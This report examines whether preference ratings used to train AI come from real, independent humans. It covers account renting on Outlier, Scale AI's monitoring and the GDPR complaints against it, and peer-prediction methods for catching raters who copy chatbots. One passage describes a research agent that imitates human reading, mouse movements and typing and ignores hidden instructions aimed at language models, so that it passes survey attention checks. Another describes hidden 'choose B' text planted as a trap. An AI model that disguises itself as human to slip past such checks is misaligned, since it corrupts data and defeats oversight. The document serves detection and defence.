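Several blockchain projects advertise training data from verified people, but their own pages don't establish that these claims are true. The closest to the reconstructed design is a hackathon prototype by Silas Ashar, described in Chainlink's *PureSapiens*. A user passes a World ID check and then chats with an AI model. The software attaches the user's pseudonym to the conversation. Several independent computers remove personal details, score how useful the conversation would be for training, and must agree before a blockchain records the result.

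In this prototype, a language model does the scoring, so the human supplies a conversation rather than a preference between answers. A verified user could paste in text from a chatbot, so the project overstates when it promises that World ID "guarantees human origin." The description assumes that all the computing takes place in a secure enclave on Amazon's servers or something similar, even though it claims that the system requires no trust. Chainlink reports neither a trained model nor a comparison with unverified data.

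*TRUST* (2026) proposes a marketplace for preference data in which three to five people label each item without seeing one another's answers. Each rater first commits to a choice by submitting a hash of it combined with a random number, and later reveals both. Raters lose part of a deposit if the marketplace judges their work to be poor.

A deposit discourages careless work but doesn't limit how many accounts one person can have. If an attacker pays the deposits for two of the three accounts that label an item, and the marketplace measures quality by agreement, the honest rater loses money.

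Other projects are less specific. HUMAN Protocol, which gathers labels through the hCaptcha service, proposed a partnership with Worldcoin in which "verified human contributors" would label data. The proposal contains a roadmap but no results. Reppo's *The Alignment Problem* describes a reward scheme called Proof of Human Alignment but doesn't explain how Reppo would verify that contributors are human. *Beyond AGI Control* proposes a system called BeTrueCore that would let the public express its wishes anonymously. It would use the face scan on each person's own phone, which can't detect someone who registers again with another phone.

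World's main partnerships are in other areas. The uses it announced in April 2026 included dating profiles, digital signatures and concert tickets, according to Axios, but not rating AI outputs.

### What do ordinary rating platforms do?

Rating platforms commonly check an identity document when someone signs up. Prolific sells preference data from "verified participants" and domain experts, and lists Google and Hugging Face among the organisations that trust it. On its sales page, Prolific doesn't specify how it verifies people or how much verification improves a trained model.

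A platform that knows a rater's name can withhold it from the developer and share only a participant code, country and qualifications. This provides much of the benefit of anonymous credentials without new cryptography, and the platform usually needs the rater's details anyway to pay them. Anonymous credentials are therefore more useful for chatbot users who click thumbs-up, because they have no contract and may not want their names connected to their prompts.

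The main weakness of sign-up checks for paid raters is that each platform can look for duplicates only among its own members. If a developer buys ratings from three platforms, it will count a rater who works for all three as three people, because the platforms identify her by unrelated codes. If all three required a credential from the same issuer and used the same project name, the developer could count her once without learning her name. A developer could try this on a single project to see how many duplicates turn up.

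## Is the person who passed the identity check the one doing the rating?

A platform that checks a passport at sign-up knows who opened the account, but not who uses it a week later. Delivery riders and drivers have long rented out their accounts, and a similar trade now exists for AI training accounts. The best-documented case is Outlier, which the US company Scale AI runs. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports that Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, who write prompts, rank chatbot answers and correct model output. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, and Scale's reported customers also include OpenAI and Google.

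### Accounts for sale and for rent

For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, the reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade these accounts. They found that members mentioned Outlier most often but also offered accounts on CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. One WhatsApp group had about 1,000 members.

The reporters first posed as "Bartolome", a resident of Spain. A man with a Kenyan phone number who called himself Felix wanted Bartolome's help to open a Spanish Outlier account that Felix could use or possibly sell. Felix said he obtained ten such accounts a day. He began the application with Bartolome's phone number, and the reporters broke off contact when Outlier asked for photo ID.

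A seller called Rehan then offered them a European account for $70 and said it paid $35 an hour. They sent the money, and then another $30 when he asked for it, but refused when he asked for $50 more. They never received an account. The episode shows that Rehan would take money for a verified account, but not that he had one.

In a second experiment, the reporters posed as "Tudor", an account owner offering 40% of the earnings to someone who would do the work. A man in India offered Tudor access to an Indian account for $25. Six people from Kenya also got in touch. One of them, Victor, showed a Canadian account he said he had worked on the week before, and said its owner gave him 50%. Another showed images of his work on an Italian account. A third, Mugo, said he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

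These offers and screenshots, the main evidence that people rent accounts, all came from strangers who wanted Tudor's business and had reason to exaggerate their experience. Some support comes from legitimate workers. Raters in Europe and North America get emails from people offering to work on their accounts for a cut of the pay, and an American student in Germany told the reporters that Outlier had started banning significantly more people. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of Outlier's ratings come from rented accounts.

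AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones doing the tasks. A spokesperson did not answer directly but said that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work, and that Outlier also uses "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection" and deactivates accounts where necessary. Only the behavioural signals and fraud detection could reveal that someone else is doing the work after sign-up, and they sometimes do so if Mugo was telling the truth about his 40 blocked accounts.

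At Rehan's opening price, the 21 accounts that reversed the earlier 60–40 split would cost $1,470. If dishonest sellers deliver only one account for every three payments, the buyer spends three times as much. Renting is more dependable, because an owner who takes a share of each week's earnings would lose that income by cheating the renter.

### Why is a Canadian account worth more than an Indian one?

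Outlier pays according to what is customary in each country. Let w be the hourly rate on a foreign account, v the rate the worker could earn on an account at home, and s the worker's share of the earnings. Renting leaves the worker better off when

s · w > v

and the owner collects (1 − s) · w for doing nothing. If the $35 account existed, a 40% share would give the worker $14 an hour and the owner $21. A British worker in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* started at $15 an hour. Forty per cent of that is $6, which is still attractive to anyone whose own account would pay less. Indian accounts find few takers because the pay is so low.

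For somebody who can't get an account at home, v is zero and any share is a gain. Scale's older platform, Remotasks, operated on a large scale in Kenya until March 2024, when it shut down there. AlgorithmWatch suggests this may be why so many of the people who replied were Kenyan, since many people there had done this kind of work.

People also share accounts without intending fraud. AlgorithmWatch notes that family members may take turns on a single account. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) describes a Venezuelan family whose 13-year-old son opened an account on the platform Hive and began labelling images. His parents and sister soon joined in the work. The children specialised in road scenes, the mother in supermarket products and the father in warehouse items. If a household like this shared one account, the platform's records would attribute everyone's work to one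 adult.

The platform's incentives can encourage account sharing. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who studied Outlier for the Paris-based research group DiPLab, told Reuters that it offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). Even someone who worked all day and night would have to finish a task about every seven minutes, so an account holder who wants the bonus has a reason to let someone else do some of the tasks.

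### What does a rented account do to training data?

A rented account misleads the developer about the rater, but the ratings still come from a human and may be good. Victor blamed suspensions on poor-quality work, so he had a reason to be careful.

Suppose 70% of people in Spain prefer answer A and 40% of people in Kenya do. If Kenyans with typical views work a fifth of the Spanish accounts, those accounts will choose A

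0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

of the time. The Bradley–Terry reward gap for Spain falls from 0.85 to 0.58. A developer comparing the two countries would also measure a difference of 24 percentage points when the real one is 30. Renting therefore tends to make people in different countries look more alike than they are. This matters most when the developer hired by country for a reason, such as finding out which phrasing sounds natural in Madrid.

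When someone rents a rater's account, the recorded qualifications can overstate or understate the renter's expertise. Outlier recruits people for subjects such as physics, mathematics and coding, and any qualification on file belongs to the account holder. A renter without that qualification may approve a plausible but faulty proof, while one who knows more than the account holder will improve the data. The developer can't tell which has happened.

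The developer may also miscount the raters. Suppose a team of eight people operates 40 accounts, and the platform allows 500 ratings per account, so each person can supply 2,500. The developer will also be too confident in the result. If opinion is evenly divided, a sample of 40 independent raters has a typical sampling error of about 8 percentage points. If there are really eight people, each giving the same answer on all five of their accounts, the error is about 18 points. When a family shares an account, the developer instead counts several people as one, and quality checks may flag the account as inconsistent because its users disagree.

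### Checking the same face again

The usual remedy is re-authentication, or repeatedly checking that the person using the account is the one who opened it. Scale has moved toward this. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), as updated in July 2024, covered identity documents "in certain instances" and did not mention facial measurements. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect that September, provides for selfies and video or audio recordings at sign-up and regularly afterwards. Scale and contractors such as the verification firm Persona can use these to measure a worker's face, and Scale can keep the measurements for up to two years after the worker last uses the service.

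Each check compares one face with one stored record, so it doesn't have to search millions of faces for a duplicate. It works well against sold accounts, because the seller is usually unavailable when the platform asks for a new selfie. It is less effective against rented accounts, whose owners have a financial reason to stay available for selfies.

The time allowed to respond to an identity check matters more for preventing account rental than the number of checks. An account owner with a day to respond can live a normal life while somebody else does the rating, but one who must respond within a minute, at an unpredictable moment during a session, has to stay close by for all the hours the renter works. This removes most of the appeal of being paid for nothing. However, a short deadline also catches honest raters who have stepped away from their desks or whose cameras have failed.

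Even a low error rate is a serious problem because most people the platform checks are honest. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 accounts are rented, and that a check flags 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 18 rented accounts and about 10 honest ones, so more than a third of the accounts it flags will be honest.

A platform that suspends people immediately will take income from some honest raters. One worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had earned about $20 to $30 by comparing pairs of AI answers on Outlier for around three days. Outlier then suspended the account for a breach of policy and paid nothing, and the worker said the company didn't properly answer questions about it. Outsiders can't judge whether the suspension was justified, which is a good argument for giving workers the evidence and a way to appeal.

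Scale also watches some workers' screens. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the company's notice of 19 August 2026. On monitored projects, software captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. The captures can include other browser tabs, notifications and information about third parties. Scale deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and can keep video for 90 days. An automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture.

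The screen-monitoring tool doesn't use the webcam, so it provides little evidence about who is working. It could show that a rater has a chatbot open in another window. But if someone renting the account does the task in the ordinary way, the screen captures may look the same as the owner's.

### The complaints against Scale AI

On 15 October 2026, DiPLab and Reversing.Works, a collective that analyses software in support of gig workers, published a report on Outlier. It draws on 35 interviews with workers in Europe and a technical analysis of the platform. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) reports that the researchers identified 16 tools that monitor workers, including some that record biometric data, social media activity and behaviour on the platform. They also found that an automated system assigns tasks based on workers' performance and behaviour. The interviews can establish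 what some workers experienced, but not how common those experiences are among 900,000 workers.

Twelve days later noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, used this research in five complaints against Scale AI, each on behalf of an individual worker. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, two complaints went to Austria's data-protection authority and one each to the authorities in France, Italy and the Netherlands. A company with a main office in the EU would normally deal with one lead authority, but Rijo explains that Scale has no such office, so the workers complained in the countries where they live and work.

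The complaints allege that outside companies' trackers run on workers' devices during paid work. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the Dutch complaint relies on a recording of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026, which showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and the analytics company Fullstory, among others. It also reports that the French complaint alleges Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input. According to Bot Mutiny, DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of an entire work session. A traffic recording is strong evidence that a connection took place, but weaker evidence of what the recipient did with the data or whether the worker had agreed to it.

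Workers have to send identity documents and face video to Persona. The complaints also allege that these checks are invasive, repeated without explanation and contrary to EU rules on biometric data. Four workers say they asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and never received an answer.

On 28 October, Scale told Reuters that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate" and that its practices are disclosed and require contributors' consent. It said that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately, and that workers switch on the screen-recording tool themselves. noyb has asked the authorities to investigate and consider fines. No authority is known to have ruled on the complaints or responded to them publicly.

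An advertising tag that sends LinkedIn the address of the page a worker has open doesn't help confirm who is rating, so Scale could remove it without making accounts easier to rent. A log of typing and cursor movements could in principle help, because a sudden change in someone's habits may mean that a different person has taken over, but it is not known whether Outlier uses the logs this way. The face checks do help verify who is rating, so the dispute over them is about whether they are lawful and whether a less intrusive check would be enough.

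### Is consent free when the work depends on it?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one basis, but only if people give it freely, which is especially doubtful when a company makes a contract conditional on data use that the contract doesn't require. Another basis is the company's legitimate interests, such as preventing fraud, provided the data use is necessary for those interests and the person's own rights don't outweigh them.

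The GDPR forbids companies to process biometric data to identify someone unless a listed exception applies. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but a company's legitimate interests are not. An ordinary photograph doesn't automatically count as biometric data, though the measurements that software takes from it to recognise a face generally do.

Scale AI emphasises consent in its public statement, but in its documents it mostly relies on other legal grounds. It gives its legitimate interest in reducing fraud as the basis for identity checks. According to Popular AI, Scale states in its screen-monitoring notice that it does not rely on consent for the monitoring. Capturing screens without relying on consent may be lawful if the authorities accept that the captures are necessary and proportionate. For facial measurements that identify workers, Scale would also need one of the listed exceptions.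 If that exception is explicit consent, its validity depends on whether a worker can really refuse.

Scale can argue that its workers have a choice. They are freelancers who can take work elsewhere, and those who refuse screen monitoring lose access only to the projects that require it. Workers may also have an alternative to the facial check "under certain circumstances", according to Scale's privacy policy.

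The choice may not help much if other projects are scarce. The student in Germany told AlgorithmWatch that tasks came only once a week. Workers in several countries also described long unpaid training for particular projects, and someone who then refuses a check has wasted that time. European data-protection authorities have long doubted that employees can freely consent to an employer's demands, because they could lose their jobs for refusing. Outlier classes its workers as independent contractors, but a person who needs the money for rent is under much the same pressure.

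Workers' consent to the face scan would be far more convincing if they could all use an alternative. If a worker could choose a short video call with a staff member, with no delay or loss of work, anyone who preferred the scan would have chosen it freely. An alternative that Scale offers only in some cases does much less to support the consent of workers who aren't offered it.

### Confirming the same person with less data

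A platform will find it harder to argue legally that storing facial measurements is necessary if another design gives similar assurance without storing them. Deleting the data sooner also reduces the harm from a breach. A stolen face record is worse than a stolen password because nobody can change their face.

One option is to compare faces on the rater's own phone. Ana, the rater from the earlier sections, would let her phone read the signed portrait from her passport's chip. When RateLab asked for a check, the phone would take a new picture, compare it with the portrait and send back a signed confirmation if they matched. RateLab would never receive either picture. World's check for Zoom makes the same kind of comparison, but uses an Orb photograph instead of a passport portrait.

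The drawback is that RateLab has to trust a phone that belongs to the person it is checking. It would need evidence from the phone's hardware that a genuine app made the comparison using a live camera, which would exclude people with older phones. Disputes would also be harder to settle, because RateLab would have no picture to look at. It could let raters who fail a check send one when they appeal.

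A simpler design asks Ana to unlock her phone with her face, fingerprint or PIN before each session. RateLab then learns only that someone who can unlock the phone is present. Ana can share her PIN or register another person's fingerprint, so the check is better evidence that her phone is being used than that she is the one using it.

Alternatively, a member of staff could call raters at random, compare their faces with their documents and ask them to explain a recent rating. The conversation would also test their expertise, and RateLab wouldn't have to record it. But one ten-minute call a year to each of 900,000 workers would take 150,000 hours of staff time.

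| Design | What the platform keeps | If someone steals the account | If the owner rents it out | If someone coerces the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password only | Login records | The thief can rate until someone notices | The renter can rate freely | No protection |
| Selfie to a verification firm | Face images and measurements | The thief should fail the next check | The owner can take the selfie | The owner passes |
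| Phone unlock | A signed confirmation | The thief needs the phone and a way to unlock it | The owner can lend the phone and PIN | The owner passes |
| Passport match on the phone | A signed confirmation | The thief should fail the next check | The owner has to appear for each check | The owner passes |
| Random video call | The result of the call | The thief should fail the call | The owner has to appear and explain the ratings | Staff may notice that something is wrong |

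A system can therefore keep less data without weakening protection. If the phone is trustworthy, the passport match stops a thief about as well as a selfie on Persona's servers does. The two are equally weak against an owner who cooperates with the renter.

Coercion defeats every kind of face check because the right person is in front of the camera. A relative or employer may be standing behind them and dictating the answers. RateLab could give each rater a second PIN, as some burglar alarms do, that appears to work normally but marks the session's ratings for deletion. It would have to keep paying for those sessions, or the missing money would reveal to the coercer that the rater had used the second PIN. Dishonest raters could then use that PIN to get paid for careless work, so RateLab would have to investigate raters who used it often.

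None of these checks changes the reason people rent accounts, but a platform could change it by paying the same rate for the same work everywhere. A rater in India would then gain nothing by working through a Canadian account for half the earnings. People who were banned or who live in countries where the platform doesn't operate would still have a reason to rent.

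## Is a verified person's rating their own judgement?

Even a verified rater who works alone may copy a chatbot's choice. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that multiple contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do that work. The work included reviewing ChatGPT prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). A week earlier, Cox (2026) had reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that the prompts contractors read can contain sensitive personal information. A contractor who pastes one into an outside chatbot may therefore also expose a stranger's private information.

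Copying a chatbot can do more damage than careless clicking, because raters who copy the same chatbot all push the result in the same direction, while random errors partly cancel out. Suppose 100 verified raters would split 60 to 40 for answer A if they read both answers, and a popular chatbot prefers B. If 30 of them, who would have split in the same proportion, copy the chatbot instead, the count becomes 42 for A and 58 for B, and A's Bradley–Terry reward minus B's falls from +0.41 to about −0.32. If the same 30 had clicked at random, A would still have won by about 57 to 43.

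### How often do paid contributors use AI?

Researchers have measured AI use mainly in written work. In June 2023, for the paper *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 each to summarise a medical abstract. Using a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's summaries, they estimated that workers had used AI for 33–46% of the submissions. The sample was only 46 summaries from 44 people, and the task was unusually easy to hand to a chatbot.

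*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up on the platform Prolific, tested whether researchers could discourage workers from using AI. It estimated that about 28% of workers used AI when nothing discouraged it. The share fell to about 16% when researchers asked workers directly not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying. Of 31 people who left clear signs of AI use, such as impossibly fast work, only 11 admitted it when asked afterwards.

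Giving written opinions in a survey is a little closer to rating. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero asked about 800 Prolific users about their habits, and 34% said they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that fewer than 10% did so very frequently. The most common reason people gave was that they needed help expressing their thoughts, and many blamed unclear instructions.

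Identity checks don't prevent participants from using AI to write their answers. Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants", but in a pilot study there, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*). Copying or pasting doesn't prove AI use, but some answers left little doubt, such as one that included "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

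For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from AI. That figure depends on what the researchers noticed, and it doesn't show what share of the answers came from AI. Nine of the 155 also admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey.

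A person can also delegate the whole task to an AI agent. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless respondents. It imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time. The experiment did not measure how many people use such agents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

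The best estimate of how common such agents are comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They used five tests that nearly all of 211 in-person participants passed and that commercial AI agents often failed. The share who failed at least one test was 2.4% in the in-person group, 6% on Prolific and 41% on a CloudResearch service that uses Mechanical Turk. An agent whose designer knew the tests in advance passed every test it attempted, but it cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1. The tests may miss people who take the survey themselves and use AI to improve their answers.

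None of these studies measured how often raters use AI to choose between two outputs. The dismissals at OpenAI are the closest evidence, but they don't show how common it is. The rate could be lower than for writing, since a rater only has to click. But raters are supposed to read both answers first, and reading two 400-word answers takes more than three minutes at 240 words a minute. A rater who skips the reading saves most of that time and is harder to catch than someone who submits a chatbot's essay.

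### Why don't text detectors work on ratings?

Text detectors rely on statistical patterns in wording, and general-purpose ones were unreliable even on whole paragraphs. In 2023, GPTZero detected only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West had generated with ChatGPT. Their own classifier was right at least 97% of the time, but they had trained it for that one task and it had about 100 words to analyse.

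A rating may be a single letter, and an "A" that a chatbot chose is identical to an "A" that a person chose, so a better detector wouldn't help. Watermarking wouldn't help either, because it slightly changes how often a model picks certain words, and the pattern shows only over many words. A developer could ask raters to explain their choices in writing, but a chatbot can write the explanation too.

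A long series of ratings contains more information than a single rating, but it may still look human even if a language model produced it. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced one human rater at a time with a language model and measured how much the group's overall agreement changed. For film ratings, the change was small enough for the two levels of agreement to count as statistically equivalent. For claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the test could not establish equivalence. Overall agreement is a coarse measure, though, because two raters can agree with a group equally often while making different choices.

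Developers can look for evidence beyond the rating. Choosing between two long answers in five seconds suggests that the rater didn't read them, although a rater who is cheating can wait before clicking. Developers can also add transparent text to the page, invisible to people, with an instruction such as "choose B". A rater who copies the whole page into a chatbot may copy the instruction too. A screenshot wouldn't show the hidden text, however, and Rilla and colleagues warn that advanced agents may detect and ignore such instructions.

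### Comparing raters with one another

Another approach, peer prediction, scores raters by how much their answers reveal about other raters' answers, so the developer doesn't need to know which answer is correct. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to detect raters who copy an AI.

Scoring raters only on how often they agree with each other would reward careless ones. If 95% of the comments in a dataset are harmless, someone who labels them all harmless without reading them will agree with accurate raters 95% of the time. An older method called correlated agreement corrects for this by subtracting the rate at which a rater's answers match a peer's answers to different questions. A rater who always gives the same label then gets a score of zero. A rater who copies an AI can still score highly, because the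 AI's answers vary from question to question and often match people's.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues remove this advantage by comparing only questions that an AI answers in the same way. For a choice between A and B, the method works as follows:

1. The developer has an AI answer all the questions, or a sample of them.
2. The developer puts the questions where the AI chose A in one group and those where it chose B in another.
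3. For each question that Ana, the rater from earlier sections, has answered, software picks a random peer who answered it too. Ana gains a point if they agree.
4. The software picks another question from the same group that this peer answered. Ana loses a point if her answer to the original question matches the peer's answer to the new one.
5. The software averages the points within each group and weights each average by the group's share of the questions.

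Within a group, the expected score is therefore

score = P(agreement on the same question) − P(agreement across different questions)

Suppose honest raters choose A 70% of the time on questions where the AI says A. On half of these questions 90% of people prefer A, and on the other half opinion is evenly divided. Two honest raters agree 82% of the time on the first half (0.9² + 0.1²) and 50% of the time on the second, which averages 66%. Their answers to two different questions match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. An honest rater therefore scores 0.66 − 0.58 = 0.08.

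If the AI answers A to every question in a group, a rater who copies it does too. An honest peer has a 70% chance of choosing A on the same question and a 70% chance on a different one, so the copier is equally likely to match the peer in both cases and scores 0. Honest raters score more because they respond to differences between the questions.

The grouping makes a large difference. Suppose there are equally many questions where the AI says B, and that they mirror the first group. Without grouping, two honest raters would agree across different questions 50% of the time, and copying the AI would earn more than honesty:

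| Rater, when paired with an honest peer | Score without grouping | Score with grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Copies the AI every time | 0.20 | 0 |
| Copies the AI on a random half of the questions | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Clicks at random | 0 | 0 |

These are long-run averages, and individual scores depend heavily on luck because each question adds 1, 0 or −1. After 180 ratings, chance typically moves a score by about 0.05, so a copier would outscore an honest rater about one time in eight, falling to about one in 40 after 500 ratings. The need for many ratings conflicts with the earlier defence of limiting each person's ratings, because scores based on only five ratings are almost pure noise.

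### What has to be true for this to work?

Several people must rate each question, which costs more than collecting one label per comparison. The method also treats raters as alike, so a careful rater with unusual tastes may score badly because their answers are little help in predicting what their peers will choose.

The main assumption is about what remains after the grouping. Let X₁ and X₂ be two people's honest answers, Z₁ and Z₂ the answers that two cheaters get from an AI, and Z the answer that the developer gets. The method requires that

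I(X₁; X₂ | Z) > max( I(Z₁; Z₂ | Z), I(Z₁; X₂ | Z) )

where I measures how much one answer reveals about another once Z is known. In other words, two honest raters must have more in common than two copiers do, and more than a copier has in common with an honest rater.

The assumption can fail because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose that in the group where the developer's AI answered A, the cheaters' chatbot answers A every time on half the questions and 60% of the time on the rest. Two cheaters who copy it would agree 76% of the time on the same question and 68% of the time across different ones. Their score would be the difference, 0.08, which is as much as two honest raters would get.

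Zhang, Pang and colleagues checked the assumption with five language models, including GPT-4. It generally held when the developer and the cheaters used the same model. Grouping by the answers of a model the cheaters hadn't used often left much more of their agreement intact. A developer who doesn't know which model cheaters use can calculate the score with several models and keep the lowest score.

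The method also assumes that people are better judges than the AI. If AI became much more accurate than people at a task, the agreement that remained between honest raters might reflect shared mistakes, and the method would reward those mistakes. The models in the experiments are far weaker than those available in 2026, so a developer would need to retest the assumption before relying on it.

### Tests on toxic comments and preferences

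The researchers tested their method on two sets of human ratings. One contained 3,459 social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other contained 10,461 comparisons between two AI answers, the kind of preference data that developers use for RLHF. Two ordinary raters and two experts from Prolific had judged each pair.

Nobody knew which of the original raters had cheated, so the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Some of these copied GPT-4, others answered at random, and the rest gave the most common label 90% of the time. The researchers measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen original rater would outscore a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

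On the preference data, the new method had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for correlated agreement and 0.65 for simple agreement. It was also more dependable, with an AUC of 0.77 or lower in the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, compared with 0.43 or lower for correlated agreement, which is worse than guessing. On the comment data, the new method scored between 0.85 and 0.94, but correlated agreement scored only slightly lower. Older methods often did better when none of the cheaters used AI.

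An AUC of 0.85 is too low to justify dismissing raters. If 100 of 1,000 raters are cheating and both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that flags 5% of honest raters would flag 45 honest raters and about 43 cheaters. A low score is better used as a reason to check a rater's work more closely.

### Cheating that escapes

The guarantee that still holds after these tests covers only what Zhang, Pang and colleagues call naive strategies. A naive cheater answers honestly some of the time and otherwise copies or guesses, without letting their own view of a question affect which they do. A guarantee against every possible strategy would require the grouping to remove nearly all the agreement that comes from the AI, which it did not do in the experiments.

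Raters who form their own opinion and then combine it with the AI's can therefore outscore honest raters. In the worked example, suppose Ana and her peer each read the answers, consult the inconsistent chatbot, and report B if either that rater or the chatbot prefers it. If the questions that divide people are unrelated to those on which the chatbot wavers, the two raters score about 0.09 with each other, compared with 0.08 for honest rating. The researchers consider such strategies impractical because they take more work than honest rating. But a rater who reads both answers and then gives in to a confident chatbot is also combining two opinions, and may not consider it cheating.

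Raters can also coordinate without AI. Suppose the longer answer is A in half the questions in a group, and everyone chooses the longer answer. They agree every time on the same question and half the time across different ones, so they score 0.5, more than six times the honest score. The developer could also group questions by which answer is longer, but only after thinking of this shortcut.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) raised a broader version of this objection in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Peer prediction can make honesty a rater's best choice when their peers are honest, but it also allows cases where nobody makes an effort and nobody gains by being the first to do so. They found that a simpler scheme, which compares some reports with those of trusted evaluators, gives stronger incentives and needs fewer trusted evaluations than many peer-prediction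 methods.

These spot checks suit questions with a right answer, such as whether a computer program works. They are less useful for questions of taste, because a trusted evaluator's preference for B doesn't show that Ana was wrong to prefer A. They can also miss a rater who misreports on purpose to gain influence but answers honestly when a question looks like a check.

### Can a developer pay for effort?

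*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that raters who are not monitored will tend to choose at random to save effort, even if they mean no harm. A flat payment per rating encourages this because raters earn the same whether or not they read the answers.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan approach the problem by designing payments for raters. In their model, raters choose how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully, and the assumptions about preferences are the same as in reward modelling. They list three properties a payment scheme should have. One concerns ruling out the situation that worried Gao and colleagues, where raters settle into answering without informing themselves. Another is a form of Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility, which broadly means that honesty is a rater's best choice when the others are honest. The third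 is that effort should be competitive with the alternatives. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement and "hope to prove" that it has all three properties, but they have not yet done so.

The worked example shows why such payments are difficult. If reading both answers takes three minutes and a rater's time is worth $15 an hour, reading costs the rater 75 cents. Honest reading raises the expected score by 0.08 per question, so the scheme must pay about $9.40 per point to make the effort worthwhile. Over 180 questions, an honest rater could expect a bonus of $135, but luck would typically move it by about $80 in either direction, so the scheme could seem unfair to raters even if it rewards honesty on average.

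If the platform pays a bonus only to raters who score above some threshold, a dishonest strategy with a lower average but more variable scores might earn the bonus more often than honesty. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, propose a stricter standard. Honesty should give a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy would. They found that no existing method naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions. A platform can meet it by turning each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, but this often makes the payments less sensitive to the quality of the work. They also offer a new mechanism that provably meets the standard for questions with two possible answers.

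Asking each rater for more information can also reduce the effect of luck. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) scores people on rankings instead of single choices, by checking how often two raters put the same pair of items in the same order. If Ana and a peer both rank the same four answers, there are six pairs to compare. If they agree on five and disagree on one, their Kendall tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. This scoring rewards careful ranking, but two people who copy the same chatbot's ranking would also agree, so a developer would still need a way to account for AI answers.

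### When does AI help improve a rating?

Some developers deliberately let raters use AI. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that builds reward models from human and AI labels, gave annotators strict guidelines for using language models. On objective questions, a model judged in advance whether each response was correct, so annotators didn't have to check it with a chatbot themselves, though they generally still read the response. If an annotator couldn't tell which response was better, the project discarded the pair.

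AI help can correct mistakes that a rater would want to avoid. A rater comparing two medical answers may not notice that one recommends ten times the safe dose, and a tool that points this out helps them choose the answer they would prefer if they knew. Banning AI can also make work worse. In the Prolific study by Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries that appeared to come from AI kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for those that appeared to be written by humans. Asking workers directly not to use AI lowered the share of keywords kept, even in summaries that appeared to be written by humans.

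Whether the help is acceptable depends on what it replaces. Xu, one of the researchers who surveyed Prolific users, told Zulkey that using AI to sharpen an opinion one already has is less worrying than asking it what people tend to think. In preference rating, people who use a tool to check a date or run code still decide for themselves which answer is better, but they may not if they use the tool to pick the better answer.

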